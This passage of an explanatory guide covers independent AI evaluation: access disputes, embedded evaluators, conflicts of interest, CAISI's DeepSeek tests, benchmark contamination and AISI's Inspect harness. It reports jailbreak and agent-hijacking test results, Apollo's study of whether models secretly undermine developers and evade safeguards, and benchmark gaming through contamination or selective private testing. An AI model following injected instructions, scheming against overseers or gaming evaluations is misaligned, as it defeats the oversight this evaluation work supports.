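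Later that month, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. De Zoete acknowledged that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1. He also said that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release and still had early access to some of the world's most capable models.

On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep their newest models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) carried the story on 25 September. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director.

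Politico relied on two unnamed sources, a senior administration official and someone with knowledge of the matter. The official said the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", as quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Anthropic declined to comment, and neither OpenAI nor the White House responded immediately.

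On 11 October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cited a report in The Telegraph that the White House was reversing its decision. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, confirmed on the record that month that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited conversations with the US government but said that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", The Indian Express reports.

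There is good evidence that AISI didn't have access to Mythos 5.1 at launch, that it tested Astra before release, and that it had access to new models in October. The account of the White House's request and its reasons comes from Politico's unnamed sources, and the account of the reversal comes from press reports that fit what Narayan said. Anthropic's remark about working with the US government makes the request more plausible, but doesn't confirm it. Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1.

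Narayan did not list every model being tested, so it is unclear from his statement whether AISI has received Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 or the two newer GPT-6 models.

The reported request was for the United States to test first, not for a permanent ban. AISI's early access to Astra could be consistent with that request if American officials had already finished testing the model. But a delay can do as much harm as a refusal, because if AISI gets access only after the launch, it can no longer help the developer fix a weakness before the public gets the model.

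### The EU's right to demand access

The European Union doesn't have to rely on goodwill in the same way. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Under Article 92, its AI Office can evaluate a model if the documents it has requested aren't enough to show whether the provider is following the rules. It can also investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, for example after a warning from its panel of independent scientists.

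The Commission can ask for access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It must give its reasons and set a deadline. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the Commission can appoint outside experts, a university group or non-profit could test a model under the Commission's legal powers.

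It is unclear whether the AI Office has used this power yet. The power is better suited to investigating a particular concern than to testing every model before launch. AISI, by contrast, tries to test the leading models before launch.

For routine outside testing, the EU relies more on its code of practice, which developers can follow to show they comply with the Act. The code calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify what this means in practice. A developer might think a week with the public version is appropriate for a test of biological risks, while the evaluator wants a month with the safeguards off. Anyone negotiating access under the code should get the model version, tools, documents and dates in writing.

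### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. The two companies have since made quite different arrangements.

Anthropic first named the consultancy Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic added METR in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Outsiders with access to this material can tell the public what they conclude.

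Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, roughly what its own risk assessors have. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings. METR's study of faster AI research, published in November, was a separate project that began before the pledge, according to an Anthropic co-founder's statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

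OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. The evaluators get some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, depending on the assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they get less than the employee-level access Altman promised.

The table gives the main arrangements for which the companies or evaluators have described specific terms.

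| Host | Evaluator | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Models, safety practices and risk management | Six staff with employee-like access; can publish without approval, subject to redactions |
| Anthropic | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
| Anthropic | Accenture's Faculty | Model evaluations, adversarial testing and whether models behave as intended | Early stage, with more limited access and publication rights than METR |
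| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | The internal workings of models in training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

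Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo will test four claims, including that training did not reward models for undermining their developers and that models have not tried to do so during internal use. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide training data, earlier versions of its models, monitoring records and access to researchers. With these, Apollo can look for bad behaviour and its causes. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

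Critics object most to how much control the companies keep. The companies choose the evaluators and negotiate the scope, and either company could decline to renew an arrangement. Kalkar and colleagues fear that if this becomes normal, independent evaluation will mostly serve developers' needs. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no such ties.

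Others doubt that the teams are big enough. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He compared METR's team with the resident examiners at large banks, who have more staff and long-established procedures. He would still rather have six people inside Anthropic than none. A team of six can examine a few specific claims in depth, so its size is less of a problem if nobody presents the result as an audit of the whole company.

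Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to a CNBC report that Formosa Deportiva reposted as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders. An embedded evaluator should therefore ask for private interviews and a written promise that the company won't punish anyone for taking part.

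## Paying for the evaluation and keeping it independent

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its work inside the company, but it can decline to renew the arrangement. Because an evaluator can be independent in some respects but not others, it helps to check five parts of independence separately.

| Part | What to check | Common weakness in a government institute | Common weakness in a community group |
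|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Who pays, for how long, and whether the result affects payment | Ministers or legislators set the budget | Short grants and free credits from developers |
| Access | Who can take away the model or the computing power | Developers take part voluntarily | Developers can end an agreement or close an account |
| Political direction | Who can change the subject or the timing | Ministers, and the interests of national industry | Donors' priorities |
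| Careers and social ties | Past jobs, job offers, shares and relationships | Senior staff who came from leading developers | The same, plus donors with stakes in AI companies |
| Conclusions | Who decides what the report says | Officials, or developers with secrets to protect | Contract terms, and the need for a publishable result |

### Who pays

Government institutes have larger budgets than community-run evaluators. AISI's 2025 recruitment material listed funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American centre in the 2024 financial year, roughly an eighth of AISI's figure, although that excludes the experts from other agencies who help with its classified tests. A developer can't punish either body for an unwelcome finding by refusing to pay.

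Developers' money can still reach a public institute. In July 2025 AISI launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under control, with Anthropic among its backers. The fund pays for research, not tests of Anthropic's models, but readers of an AISI report on Claude would want to know about Anthropic's backing.

Community groups rely on volunteers, grants and credits. Volunteers are unpaid and independent, but they stop when they run out of time. Grants support work for longer. Open Philanthropy, a large American foundation, invited proposals for work on AI capability testing until April 2025, and expected to give between $200,000 and $5 million over six months to two years. A $5 million grant spread over two years comes to $2.5 million a year, about 3 per cent of AISI's budget. Developers replace their leading models every few months, so a team may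 need a new grant to repeat its tests. The foundation also reports that the British and American institutes have used benchmarks it funded, so a donor's priorities can influence government testing too.

Some non-profits refuse fees from the companies they test. METR has taken no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. SecureBio asks companies to cover its costs in some cases and takes no money in others. Kalkar and colleagues point out that refusing fees removes one conflict of interest but still lets the company set the terms. An invited evaluator may still face limits on what it can report, and a paid one also has an incentive to keep the company as a customer. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind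 the state's recent bills on AI auditors, who raises a similar concern that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they assess.

Financial auditing can go badly wrong when the auditor depends on its client for income. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* gives the example of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for other services, which gave the firm a strong reason to keep Enron happy. Losing a client would hurt a non-profit with 20 staff and three possible customers much more than it would have hurt Andersen, which was then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world.

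Academics have a different incentive, because a paper that finds a problem is easier to publish than one that finds none. Suppose 20 teams each test a harmless system, using the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. On average, one team will find a problem that isn't there, and its paper will be the easiest to publish. So research done without company money can still be biased, in this case against the company.

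### What AEF-1 asks of an evaluator

In 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published a standard for independent testing, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Its lead author, Conrad Stosz, chairs the forum and works for Transluce, a non-profit evaluator. The standard applies to one evaluation at a time, so the same organisation could meet it in one evaluation and fail it in another.

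As Adan and colleagues summarise the technical conditions, an evaluator needs at least open-ended query access, meaning the freedom to send the model any prompt, and ideally access to its internals. She also needs enough computing power to explore and refine her tests, and enough time to do the work thoroughly. She must control the scope, the methods and how she presents the results.

SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and has published how it meets each group of conditions.

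| Group of conditions | SecureBio's practice |
|---|---|
| Sufficient access and resources | Tests a version close to the one the developer will release, and asks for another without safety filters or safety training. Says publicly which versions it had and whether its access fell short. |
| Few conflicts of interest | Never accepts money that depends on the result. Discloses funding, or the lack of it, and other possible conflicts. Gives developers no control over its research. |
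| Control over the analysis | Chooses its methods and writes its own public reports. Developers see a draft so that they can point out confidential business information. |
| Transparent methods and results | Names the tests, tools, settings and model versions, gives the results and says how long it had access. |
| Protection of sensitive information | Withholds hazardous material and protected intellectual property, and says whether the omissions affect its conclusions. Developers can't remove a result because it looks bad. |

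These are SecureBio's own statements about itself, and a reader should check the terms of each job. For example, SecureBio needed Anthropic's approval to publish its work on the company's August risk report. SecureBio's rules for model assessments may not have applied, because it was reviewing a chapter of a company document, but someone who knew only its general principles would have expected it to have more freedom to publish.

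The standard has weak points on conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, identifies several:

- The check on evaluators' employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers.
- An evaluator must disclose that a competitor owns it, but the standard doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling it.
- The rules are too lenient about family, friends and colleagues.
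- An evaluator's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.
- The standard can't stop a company from using future access to influence a current evaluation.

He illustrates the problem with an invented evaluator who co-founds an AI company, gives his shares to his sister, and then evaluates the company's product using funding from their father's charity. Halfway through the evaluation, his sister offers him a better-paid job.

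Tighter rules could close most of these gaps. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and a waiting period for people who move between companies and auditors, in either direction. It also proposes standard contract terms, so that a company can't shop around for the most agreeable auditor. The forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), goes beyond disclosure by asking leading AI companies to use evaluators that no such company owns or governs and that have no other significant business with them. Companies have no legal obligation to follow the letter.

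An evaluator's interest in future access is harder to deal with, because both sides know the company will have another model to test next year, and a disclosure form doesn't change that.

### Access that a developer can take back

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims and add expertise "where appropriate", which leaves much to the developers' judgement. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant deeper access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) calls the result a lopsided power dynamic.

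Self-censorship is difficult to detect because an evaluator that never writes a paragraph leaves nothing to leak, whereas someone may leak a draft that a company has cut. One useful sign is whether an evaluator has published something unwelcome and kept its access. METR has done this at least once. It publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's models had crossed a risk threshold, and it still works inside the company. We can't tell from one case how METR would behave if its access were in real doubt.

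Outside the EU, government institutes also rely on developers to grant access voluntarily, and the 2026 dispute over British access suggests that a foreign government can interfere with it. Testing a model with downloadable weights avoids both problems.

### Ministers and national industry

A government institute's work can also conflict with its government's other interests. AISI belongs to a department that wants AI companies to invest in Britain. The department announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services on the same day in February 2025 that it renamed the institute. The agreement doesn't show that anyone softened a test of Claude, but the same ministers oversee the institute and want to attract a company whose models it tests.

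The American centre is more openly committed to national interests. NIST (2026), its parent body, said that the centre would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the international network of institutes, as well as for high-quality measurement. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House had already told the centre to study leading Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. Politicians therefore chose the subject of the tests and already had a view of what they would find.

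### The American tests of Chinese models

The centre, then called CAISI, published its evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. The evaluation used 19 benchmarks to compare three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). CAISI downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran them on its own servers, so the results apply to the models and not to DeepSeek's app or website.

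The main findings were:

- **Capability:** The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20 per cent more.
- **Cost:** GPT-5-mini cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.
- **Jailbreaks:** With a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests. The American figure was 8 per cent.
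- **Hijacking:** CAISI hid malicious instructions in material that an AI agent would read during a task. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on leading American models.
- **Propaganda:** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many false or misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the results showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Critics saw the evaluation as political. Eric Hartford, who develops open models, accused NIST of turning open science into a security scare. He correctly pointed out that the evaluation had found no back door or spyware in DeepSeek's models. This matters to buyers because a model that is easy to trick is a different problem from one that spies on its users.

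The charge is strongest for the propaganda test. CAISI counted only Chinese government narratives, so an American model that repeated false claims from the US government would have lost no marks. A neutral test would cover several governments. Choosing this measure looks political even if the staff scored every answer honestly.

The security results are harder to dismiss. CAISI described its methods and used weights that anyone can download, and its American group included an open-weight model, gpt-oss. Outside evidence also supports them. In January 2025, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania used an automated jailbreak to send the original R1 50 harmful requests from an academic benchmark, and it complied with all of them. But Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American open-weight model, complied with 96 per cent. Poor resistance to jailbreaks therefore seems to depend more on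 how much safety training a developer does than on its nationality.

Cisco's study came before CAISI's and used an older model and different prompts, so it was not a replication. It is unclear whether anyone has repeated CAISI's tests. An outsider could rerun the jailbreak test on R1-0528 fairly cheaply, but would need CAISI's prompts and scoring rules to check the figure of 94 per cent.

CAISI's later work gives some reason to think its staff report what they find. Its evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, found heavy censorship in Chinese but much less in English, a difference that a propagandist might have left out. AISI joined it in testing Kimi K3, which gives a second government a chance to object to the methods. In AISI's own cyber tests, two Chinese open-weight models were several months behind the leading closed ones, which is consistent with CAISI's finding of a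 gap.

CAISI's choice of which evaluations to publish remains a problem. In late 2024, under its original name, it published tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 jointly with the British institute. It has completed dozens of evaluations in all, but the detailed ones it has published since then appear to be mostly of Chinese models. If the centre gives American companies their bad results in private and publishes those of Chinese companies, the public will get a distorted comparison even if every figure is accurate. The DeepSeek evaluation gives a buyer reasonable evidence that R1-0528 needs extra protection, but much weaker evidence that American models in general are safe.

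### Who controls the design and the computers

In the best study of independence in community-run evaluation, Adan and colleagues examined twelve evaluation projects in Africa from 2022 to 2025 and asked who held two kinds of authority.

Design authority is the power to decide what an evaluation tests and how. It has two levels. Framework authority is the power to set the rules, such as what counts as harm and how to score an answer. Content authority is the narrower power to supply tasks, data or translations that fit those rules. Infrastructure authority is control of the computing power, data, money and model access that the evaluation depends on. The researchers counted a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own resource because the donor can't normally withdraw it during the funded period. They counted a company's free credits as giving the evaluator partial control at most.

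Three people coded each project separately from public documents and then settled their disagreements. In eight of the twelve projects, African evaluators ran or contributed to tests of models.

| Who held the authority | Projects | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|
| Others controlled both design and infrastructure | Government institutes' joint multilingual test | None |
| Shared design, others controlled infrastructure | Kenya's part in the institutes' joint test of agents | Minimal |
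| African-led design, others controlled infrastructure | Uhura, AfroBench, IrokoBench | Partial |
| African-led design, partial control of infrastructure | Lelapa AI's InkubaLM | Partial |
| African teams controlled both | Sunbird AI, SAfriSenti | High |

Of the other four, two were medical studies with no African author in a design or analysis role, and two reviewed documents without running a model.

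Control over an evaluation's design never produced more than partial independence on its own. The IrokoBench team designed a benchmark for African languages but relied on computing credits from five sources, each with its own application and time limit. The team would have to apply again to test next year's models. Uhura used free credits from OpenAI to test models that included OpenAI's, and several of its authors had ties to a model provider. Nothing in the study suggests that this changed the results, but OpenAI could have declined to supply more credits if its models had scored badly.

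The two high-scoring projects were cheap. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, studied how much data speech recognition needs in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu, and a Hewlett Foundation grant paid for about 20 hours of computing on high-end chips. SAfriSenti, a South African project on recognising sentiment in text, had no outside funding and used university hardware and some rented computing. It relied on volunteers to label its data, which limited its size. Neither project tested the safety of a leading commercial model. They show that a small team can be independent when it picks a question it can afford, but not that it could run an independent pre-release test of GPT-6 Astra.

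More computing power would not always help. One of the medical studies used ultrasound scans from hospitals in five African countries and ran on a single consumer graphics card in Barcelona. African co-authors collected the images, while researchers elsewhere designed the study and analyzed the data.

Adan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the pattern follows from their definitions. They treat the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence, so a team without its own infrastructure could hardly score high. Twelve visible projects are also too few for a statistical conclusion. Still, a buyer can take two practical questions from the study: who wrote the scoring rules, and who could switch off the computers?

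AEF-1 is demanding. In the same study, none of the eight projects with African evaluators documented all of its minimum conditions. Adan and colleagues think few academic evaluations anywhere would, and note that most organisations that draft such standards already have the resources to meet them. A buyer who insists on full compliance might therefore exclude a careful university team and keep a well-funded evaluator with closer ties to the industry. The buyer would do better to ask which conditions an evaluation fails, and whether they matter for its conclusion.

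### Two cases from capability testing

FrontierMath measures what models can do, and Chatbot Arena measures which answers people prefer. Neither is a safety test, but their conflicts of interest are unusually well documented, and the same conflicts could arise in safety testing.

Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of unpublished problems by professional mathematicians. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of them, compared with about 2 per cent for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Epoch's contract had prevented it from saying so earlier, and some of the mathematicians had written problems without knowing who was paying. OpenAI also had most of the problems and solutions, and had verbally agreed not to train on them.

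Epoch admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. It later explained that OpenAI owned the 300 problems the company had commissioned, but that Epoch was withholding the solutions to about 50 of them. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored around 10 per cent. The difference from OpenAI's own result doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated, because OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power, and the set of problems had also changed.

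Hidden problems are a sensible safeguard, though a small set can only detect a large distortion. A model with a true score of 25 per cent will usually score between 13 and 37 per cent on a set of 50 problems by chance alone. SecureBio also keeps some of its biology tasks entirely private and regularly checks whether models do worse on them than on the others, which would suggest that the others had leaked.

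Chatbot Arena had a selection problem because companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh, Nan and colleagues, reported in April 2025 that Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models on the site before releasing Llama 4. The paper also estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30 per cent.

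Private testing can raise a score even if no version is better than another. Suppose all 27 versions are equally good, and random variation in the votes gives each score a standard error of 10 points. The highest of the 27 scores will average about 20 points above the true value. New votes after the release would remove this error, but not the advantage of knowing what voters like.

The site's operators replied that they had disclosed their policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that every developer could use it. They said private tests help companies learn what people prefer, and disputed some of the paper's figures. Several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, which has models on the same leaderboard, so the critics had an interest too.

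Both sides agreed on the main fact, that companies could test several versions of a model privately. The operators promised to change how they choose models to show voters. They had already tightened their rules that month, after Meta reached second place with a version of Llama 4 that was tuned for conversation and was not the one it released. The released version later ranked 32nd.

The company that now runs the site raised $100 million in May 2025 and began selling evaluations to AI developers a few months later. The site's voters are still unpaid members of the public. Anyone who relies on the ranking now has to consider that some of the companies it ranks may also be customers.

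### Shared careers and a shared outlook

Evaluators and developers also hire from the same small group of people. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI. Transluce's *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI*, an appeal to donors, mentions researchers from Google DeepMind and says Transluce regularly competes with the top companies for staff.

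Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that this extends to boards and donors. A member of METR's board was also a founding adviser to Transluce. The head of Guidelight, another member of the AI Evaluator Forum, once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and later worked for a philanthropic fund. He writes that many of the forum's members grew with funding from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has given heavily to work on AI risk. He acknowledges exceptions, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology.

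Evaluators who share a background may miss the same things. If they all worry most about a model escaping human control, they may not think to check how it treats job applicants. Shared software, such as Inspect, can make this more likely. Transluce says more than 25 organisations, including Anthropic, METR and government evaluators, have used its tool for analysing what AI agents do.

Some campaigners go further and say that outside evaluation serves the companies. They think a company that wants to build something dangerous should have to prove that it is safe, but evaluators let the company proceed unless someone else proves a danger. They also argue that the company gets free expert help and can tell the public that outsiders tested its model, while the evaluators stay polite to protect their access. Talented people who might have campaigned for strict laws, they say, write tests instead.

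METR answered part of this charge early on. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* said that METR had not audited GPT-4 or Claude, only run informal pilots, and that its priority was to develop methods that governments or other evaluators could use. If companies present a pilot as certifying that a model is safe, the evaluator should correct them, but the evaluator has not made that claim itself.

The best argument for hiring evaluators from the AI industry is that few people know how to test a leading AI model, and most of them learned by building one. Financial regulators hire from banks for the same reason. An institute that refused to employ anyone from the industry would have fewer conflicts of interest but would probably miss more problems. Evaluators also make regulation more practical, since a legislature can hardly require outside audits, as Illinois now does, if nobody knows how to carry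 them out. Some of their findings create work for companies. OpenAI, for example, had to fix the weaknesses that AISI found in GPT-5 before its release.

This reply justifies hiring people from the industry, but not every arrangement that follows from hiring them. A bank regulator has legal powers, a protected budget and rules about future jobs, whereas most AI evaluators have no legal powers, little protected funding and only the job rules they choose for themselves. The campaigners' point about the burden of proof also still stands, because it concerns what the law demands of companies, which better evaluators can't settle.

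Where an evaluator used to work is weak evidence that a particular finding is wrong. It is a better guide to which questions the evaluator might never ask. A buyer can allow for those gaps by commissioning a second team with a different background and asking both teams to publish where they disagree. The AI Evaluator Forum similarly recommends that the leading companies host several evaluators and let them report how their conclusions differ.

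### Questions about conflicts of interest

Disclosure is the least that a buyer should expect. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department, asks evaluators to signal any potential conflict in producing or reporting a result. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that evaluators could have to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts, as auditing firms do. These questions apply to a state institute as much as to a non-profit:

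1. Who paid for this evaluation, including in free credits, computing power or staff? Did any payment depend on the result?
2. What share of the evaluator's income comes from the developer, its investors or its competitors?
3. Do the evaluator's main donors hold stakes in AI companies?
4. Has anyone on the team worked or consulted for the developer in the past two years, or discussed a job with it since the evaluation began? Do they or their close relatives own shares in it?
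5. Who chose the subject, the models for comparison and the scoring rules? Did a minister or official ask for a particular comparison?
6. Who could have ended the access before the work was finished, and on what grounds?
7. Who saw the draft, what did they ask to change, and what did the evaluator change?
8. Did the developer have the questions or answers beforehand, or test other versions that nobody reported?
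9. Has the evaluator ever published a finding that its funder or host disliked, and what happened next?

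## Building the tests and running them safely

An evaluator with money and access still has to write the tasks, decide who may see them, and run them without harming anyone outside the test. Community groups and government institutes share a lot of the software they use for this. They differ more in how much they can keep secret and how much danger they can contain.

### Open and secret tests

If an evaluator publishes her questions, anyone can check whether they are fair, spot a wrong answer in the key and rerun the test on a new model. But developers train models on much of the public web, so the questions may end up in the training data. Evaluators call this contamination, and it inflates scores. Suppose a model can solve 40 per cent of problems of a certain kind, but has memorised the answers to 30 of the 100 in the test. If it solves 40 per cent of the other 70, it will score 58 per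 cent.

Contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is on a test of dangerous skills, which at least errs on the side of caution, but it makes the model look safer on a test of refusals. A developer that trains its chatbot on 200 published requests for help with fraud may bring the compliance rate down to zero, a result few buyers would think to investigate, even though the chatbot still helps when the same requests are reworded.

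Secret questions stay valid for longer and don't give attackers a list of useful topics, but outsiders have to take the test on trust. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a recent example, DualChem, which Scale AI built with the American centre and announced in October 2026. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale tested about 30 leading models. They were generally right about half the time, and the best scored roughly 67 per cent. The models usually answered even when they had identified a question as possibly dangerous.

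Scale has withheld the data so that models can't learn it. Its head of policy, Max Fenkell, argues that governments need their own tests because models overfit to widely used ones. He has a product to promote, but he is right about the problem. But no one outside Scale and the government can tell whether the best models missed a third of the questions because the chemistry is hard or because some of the questions are poor.

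Test questions are also difficult to keep secret. To test a commercial model over the internet, an evaluator must send the questions to the company's servers and rely on its promise not to store them or train on them. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, report that there is no standard way to use a private test set without this risk. They suggest that one trusted body could hold such sets and control access to them.

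Evaluators have found several compromises:

- **Hold some questions back.** SecureBio does this with its biology tasks. If a model does much better on the published questions than on the private ones, the published ones have probably leaked.
- **Publish the method but keep the tasks.** AISI gives away the software it uses for testing and withholds its most sensitive questions. Readers can examine how the software works but not whether the questions make sense.
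- **Keep adding questions.** LiveBench, a public benchmark, regularly releases new ones and draws on recent material. The price is that a score from last year and one from this year come from different tests.
- **Disguise the questions.** LingOly-TOO takes puzzles from linguistics competitions and changes how the words are spelled, so that a model has to work out the answer.
- **Ask about something nearby.** One public benchmark uses 3,668 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. A high score shows that a model knows the surrounding subject, which is weaker evidence than a test of the dangerous task itself.

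A company that wants to know whether a chatbot refuses to help with fraud needs only the first of these. When the subject is weapons, an evaluator has good reason to keep everything private, but a second institute with the right clearance should check the questions and answer key.

### One evaluation in Inspect

AISI released its harness, Inspect, in May 2024. AISI's guide, also titled *Inspect*, explains the software through a small test of whether a model can keep track of what other people believe.

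The tester starts with a dataset, a table with a question in one column and the right answer in another. In one question, Hannah and Noah walk onto a patio where a sweater is in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. Where will Hannah look for it? The right answer is the pantry, since she put it there, but for Noah it would be the bucket.

The next part is the solver, which controls what happens between the question and the final answer. The simplest solver sends the question and collects the reply. The one in the guide's example also tells the model to reason before it answers and then to criticise its own answer. A tester who left out the self-criticism might get a different score from the same model.

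This test needs no tools, but an agent test would. Inspect can let a model run code, search the web or use a computer. It can run the model's code in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the tester's other systems, and the tester can require approval before certain actions.

The scorer then compares each answer with the correct one. If it accepted only the word "pantry", it would mark "She'll check the pantry first" as wrong, so the example uses an automated judge. Finally, Inspect saves a log of the run, which the tester can read question by question. Reading twenty logs takes perhaps an hour, and the tester may find that the judge rejected good answers or that a tool never worked.

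A tester using Inspect can run the same test on another company's model by changing one option in the command. This helps explain why Inspect has spread so widely. Its creator, JJ Allaire, counted more than 50 contributors in late 2024, and the number had passed 240 by the time AISI released its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the systems it runs around Inspect. Apollo Research tried Inspect for three months and then gave up its own harness. METR has built its own testing platform on top of Inspect.

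The playbook also explains how to isolate untrusted code, track calls to commercial models and run the largest open-weight models. A volunteer group can copy the designs for free, but it still needs computers and someone to maintain them.

### Inspect Evals and the people who maintain it

Academics often publish a benchmark with whatever code they wrote for their own paper, and the next team has to get it working again. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, Allaire wrote that organisations were doing this separately, which duplicated work and left little room for peer review. So in November 2024 AISI, the London organisation Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute launched Inspect Evals, a collection of benchmarks. It had more than 70 in mid-2025 and has since passed 200.

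The project combines community and government work. Volunteers and other outsiders write many of the tests, Arcadia's engineers maintain the collection, and AISI has paid Arcadia for this work since January 2025. Open Philanthropy paid for coordinating the volunteers.

Abbas and her co-authors, who ran the project at Arcadia, explain how they turned volunteers' work into usable tests. Volunteers joined in groups of five to ten for five weeks, under one project manager. Their work went through four checks:

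1. Each volunteer wrote a plan covering the scope, the scoring and how to verify the result. The manager and another volunteer reviewed it before any coding began.
2. Volunteers worked in pairs and tried out each other's code on part of the data, while automated tests looked for basic faults.
3. Someone read the logs to make sure that a person or a leading model could actually complete the tasks. A broken tool can make a capable model look incapable.
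4. The volunteer ran a leading model and compared its score with the one in the original paper. A difference of more than 5 per cent called for an investigation.

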